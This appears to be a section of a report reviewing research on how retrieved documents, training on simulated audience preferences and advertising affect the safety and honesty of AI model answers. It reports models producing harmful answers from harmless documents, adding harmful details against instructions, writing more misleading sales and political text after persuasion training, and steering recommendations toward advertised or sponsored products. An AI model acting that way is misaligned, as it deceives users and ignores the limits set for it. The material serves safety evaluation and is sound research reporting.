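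An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after receiving safe documents. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. Given a document about why people deny climate change and how to respond, one model wrote a misleading speech denying it. In others, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't prepare models for this task. A model that has learned to refuse direct questions may not refuse when told to summarise sources. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

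A model can also appear safe because it is bad at using documents. Gemma-7B refused 22% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers. An update that made it better at using documents could therefore make the whole product less safe.

### Newer tests of retrieval

An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judges agreed, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more strictly. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and put 346 of them to five small open models. Each model answered without documents, with a set that included the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. This is how often each model gave the correct, potentially dangerous answer:

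| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that contained the answer made every model much more likely to give it, but related documents had no such general effect. When safety classifiers judged the same answers for harm instead of correctness, related documents clearly increased harm only for Qwen, which was the third-safest model without documents and the least safe with related ones.

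The random documents made answers safest, so a longer input alone doesn't explain the problem. However, many refusals in that condition cited only a lack of relevant information in the documents. A test that counts refusals would treat these as safe, although the model might answer if the retriever found a document with that information.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a broader effect in eight open models that read real web pages. Even pages that warned against a harmful act raised the average harm score of the answers by 25% compared with no page. The effect was strongest for pages closely related to the request, which are the pages a good retriever should find. Several leading closed models showed similar patterns, and harm remained elevated with filters and other defences in place.

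*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also reports that models refused fewer unsafe requests when they had wider access to documents, especially the open web. These studies indicate that testing a model without retrieval can understate its risk with retrieval. Their findings differ on whether harmless documents alone can make a model less safe, which seems to depend on the model.

### Models trained to win over an audience

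Retrieval changes only a model's input. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the model itself by training it on an audience's choices, much as a ranker learns from clicks. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

A model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers told the models to remain truthful, and the training never rewarded a statement for being false.

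The trained models then competed with the originals on new items, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the texts for misrepresentation or disinformation. These are the results for text feedback:

| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
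| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, false or misleading texts became more common. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. But Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

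The abstract gives relative increases, which make some of the changes look larger. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The results of three checks of the original model's pitches differed by more than that. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method, and its election figures combine results from different models.

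Simulated audiences also can't punish a seller for a false description, as real people can. GPT-4o-mini could not look up a claim or return a disappointing product. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matches the simulated win rate, but it confirms only that the descriptions were more persuasive, not that false claims made them so.

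The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Political disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, even though win rates improved in every setting. The harm from training therefore depends partly on the audience.

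These figures describe what the models wrote, and a feed would then select which posts to show. If 4.8% of posts contained disinformation and a ranker showed each of them twice as often as other posts, they would make up about 9% of views. Meta's ad-writing tools favour the most successful version of an ad, which can have a similar effect without retraining a model.

### An answer and an ad on the same screen

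An assistant that carries ads combines an answer model, which writes the reply, with an ad selector, which chooses the ads to show with it. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the system from the company's documentation. Ads may appear below replies to people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The selector runs a second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays, and favours ads relevant to the conversation. Google uses its existing ad auctions for AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. In some markets, it places ads inside the summaries.

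The conversation therefore influences the ad, but OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," a principle it calls "answer independence." OpenAI also says it does not place ads near conversations about health or politics. If the answer model never receives the ads or learns from their results, this separation protects answers by design, just as deleting a banned post from the index keeps it out of a feed.

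The promise matters because ChatGPT often gives direct advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,536 answers to product questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini.

No published study appears to have measured whether live ads change ChatGPT's answers. Research so far is mostly about the ads themselves. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit with 91 simulated accounts, which found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. A summary by three of the auditors, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), also focuses on who sees ads. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, an analysis for a marketing-software company, Deda (2026) examined 50,006 shopping-related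 prompts and found that one ad in seven was on the wrong topic.

KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a marketing blog post, reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer beside their ad. This is consistent with answers being independent of ads but can't establish it. If 6% of advertisers would have been cited without the ads, the 12% who were cited would mean that the ads had doubled the citation rate.

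OpenAI has made a better test possible by letting Free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could randomly assign accounts to have ads on or off, ask them the same questions and compare how often the answers recommend the advertised brands. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, they would need about 6,500 answers from each group. The test would miss any influence that entered through training, because both groups would use the same trained model.

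### When an ad reaches the answer model

The separation is important because ads can influence a model that reads them. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models in a controlled experiment on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This result doesn't describe ChatGPT if OpenAI keeps its promises, but it suggests that labelling an ad doesn't prevent this influence.

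An operator can also ask the model to favour sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much after the operator gently nudged them. In its newer tests on 12 models, a short request from the user for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations. Ordinary performance tests might not reveal such a nudge. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include ads in its answers lowered its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks, while users struggled to tell which content was sponsored.

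Ads can reach the answer model through outside tools, even if the assistant's own ad selector is completely separate from the model. Assistants increasingly call such tools, for example to search for products, and the tools' replies become part of the model's input. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that provide these tools and also serve ads. OpenAI's statement about its own ads doesn't guarantee that text from other companies' tools is free of advertising.

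### Testing the product people use

Researchers often test a model through its API, the interface for software developers, because it is easier to automate than the consumer chatbot. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the API and the chatbot shared, on average, only 12.0% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, since the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. Still, an API test may leave out documents that shape the answers chatbot users receive.

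A safety test of the finished product would send the same harmful requests through its retriever, tools and filters, and judge the final answers. Testers would have to repeat it whenever any of these parts changed, because the combination can fail even when each part passes, as with the agents that became unsafe only after three harmless updates. The filters might remove much of the harm found when models are tested alone.

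Outside researchers can do only part of this work. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the companies' terms of service and could have led to a ban. Saravanan and Fraser ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.
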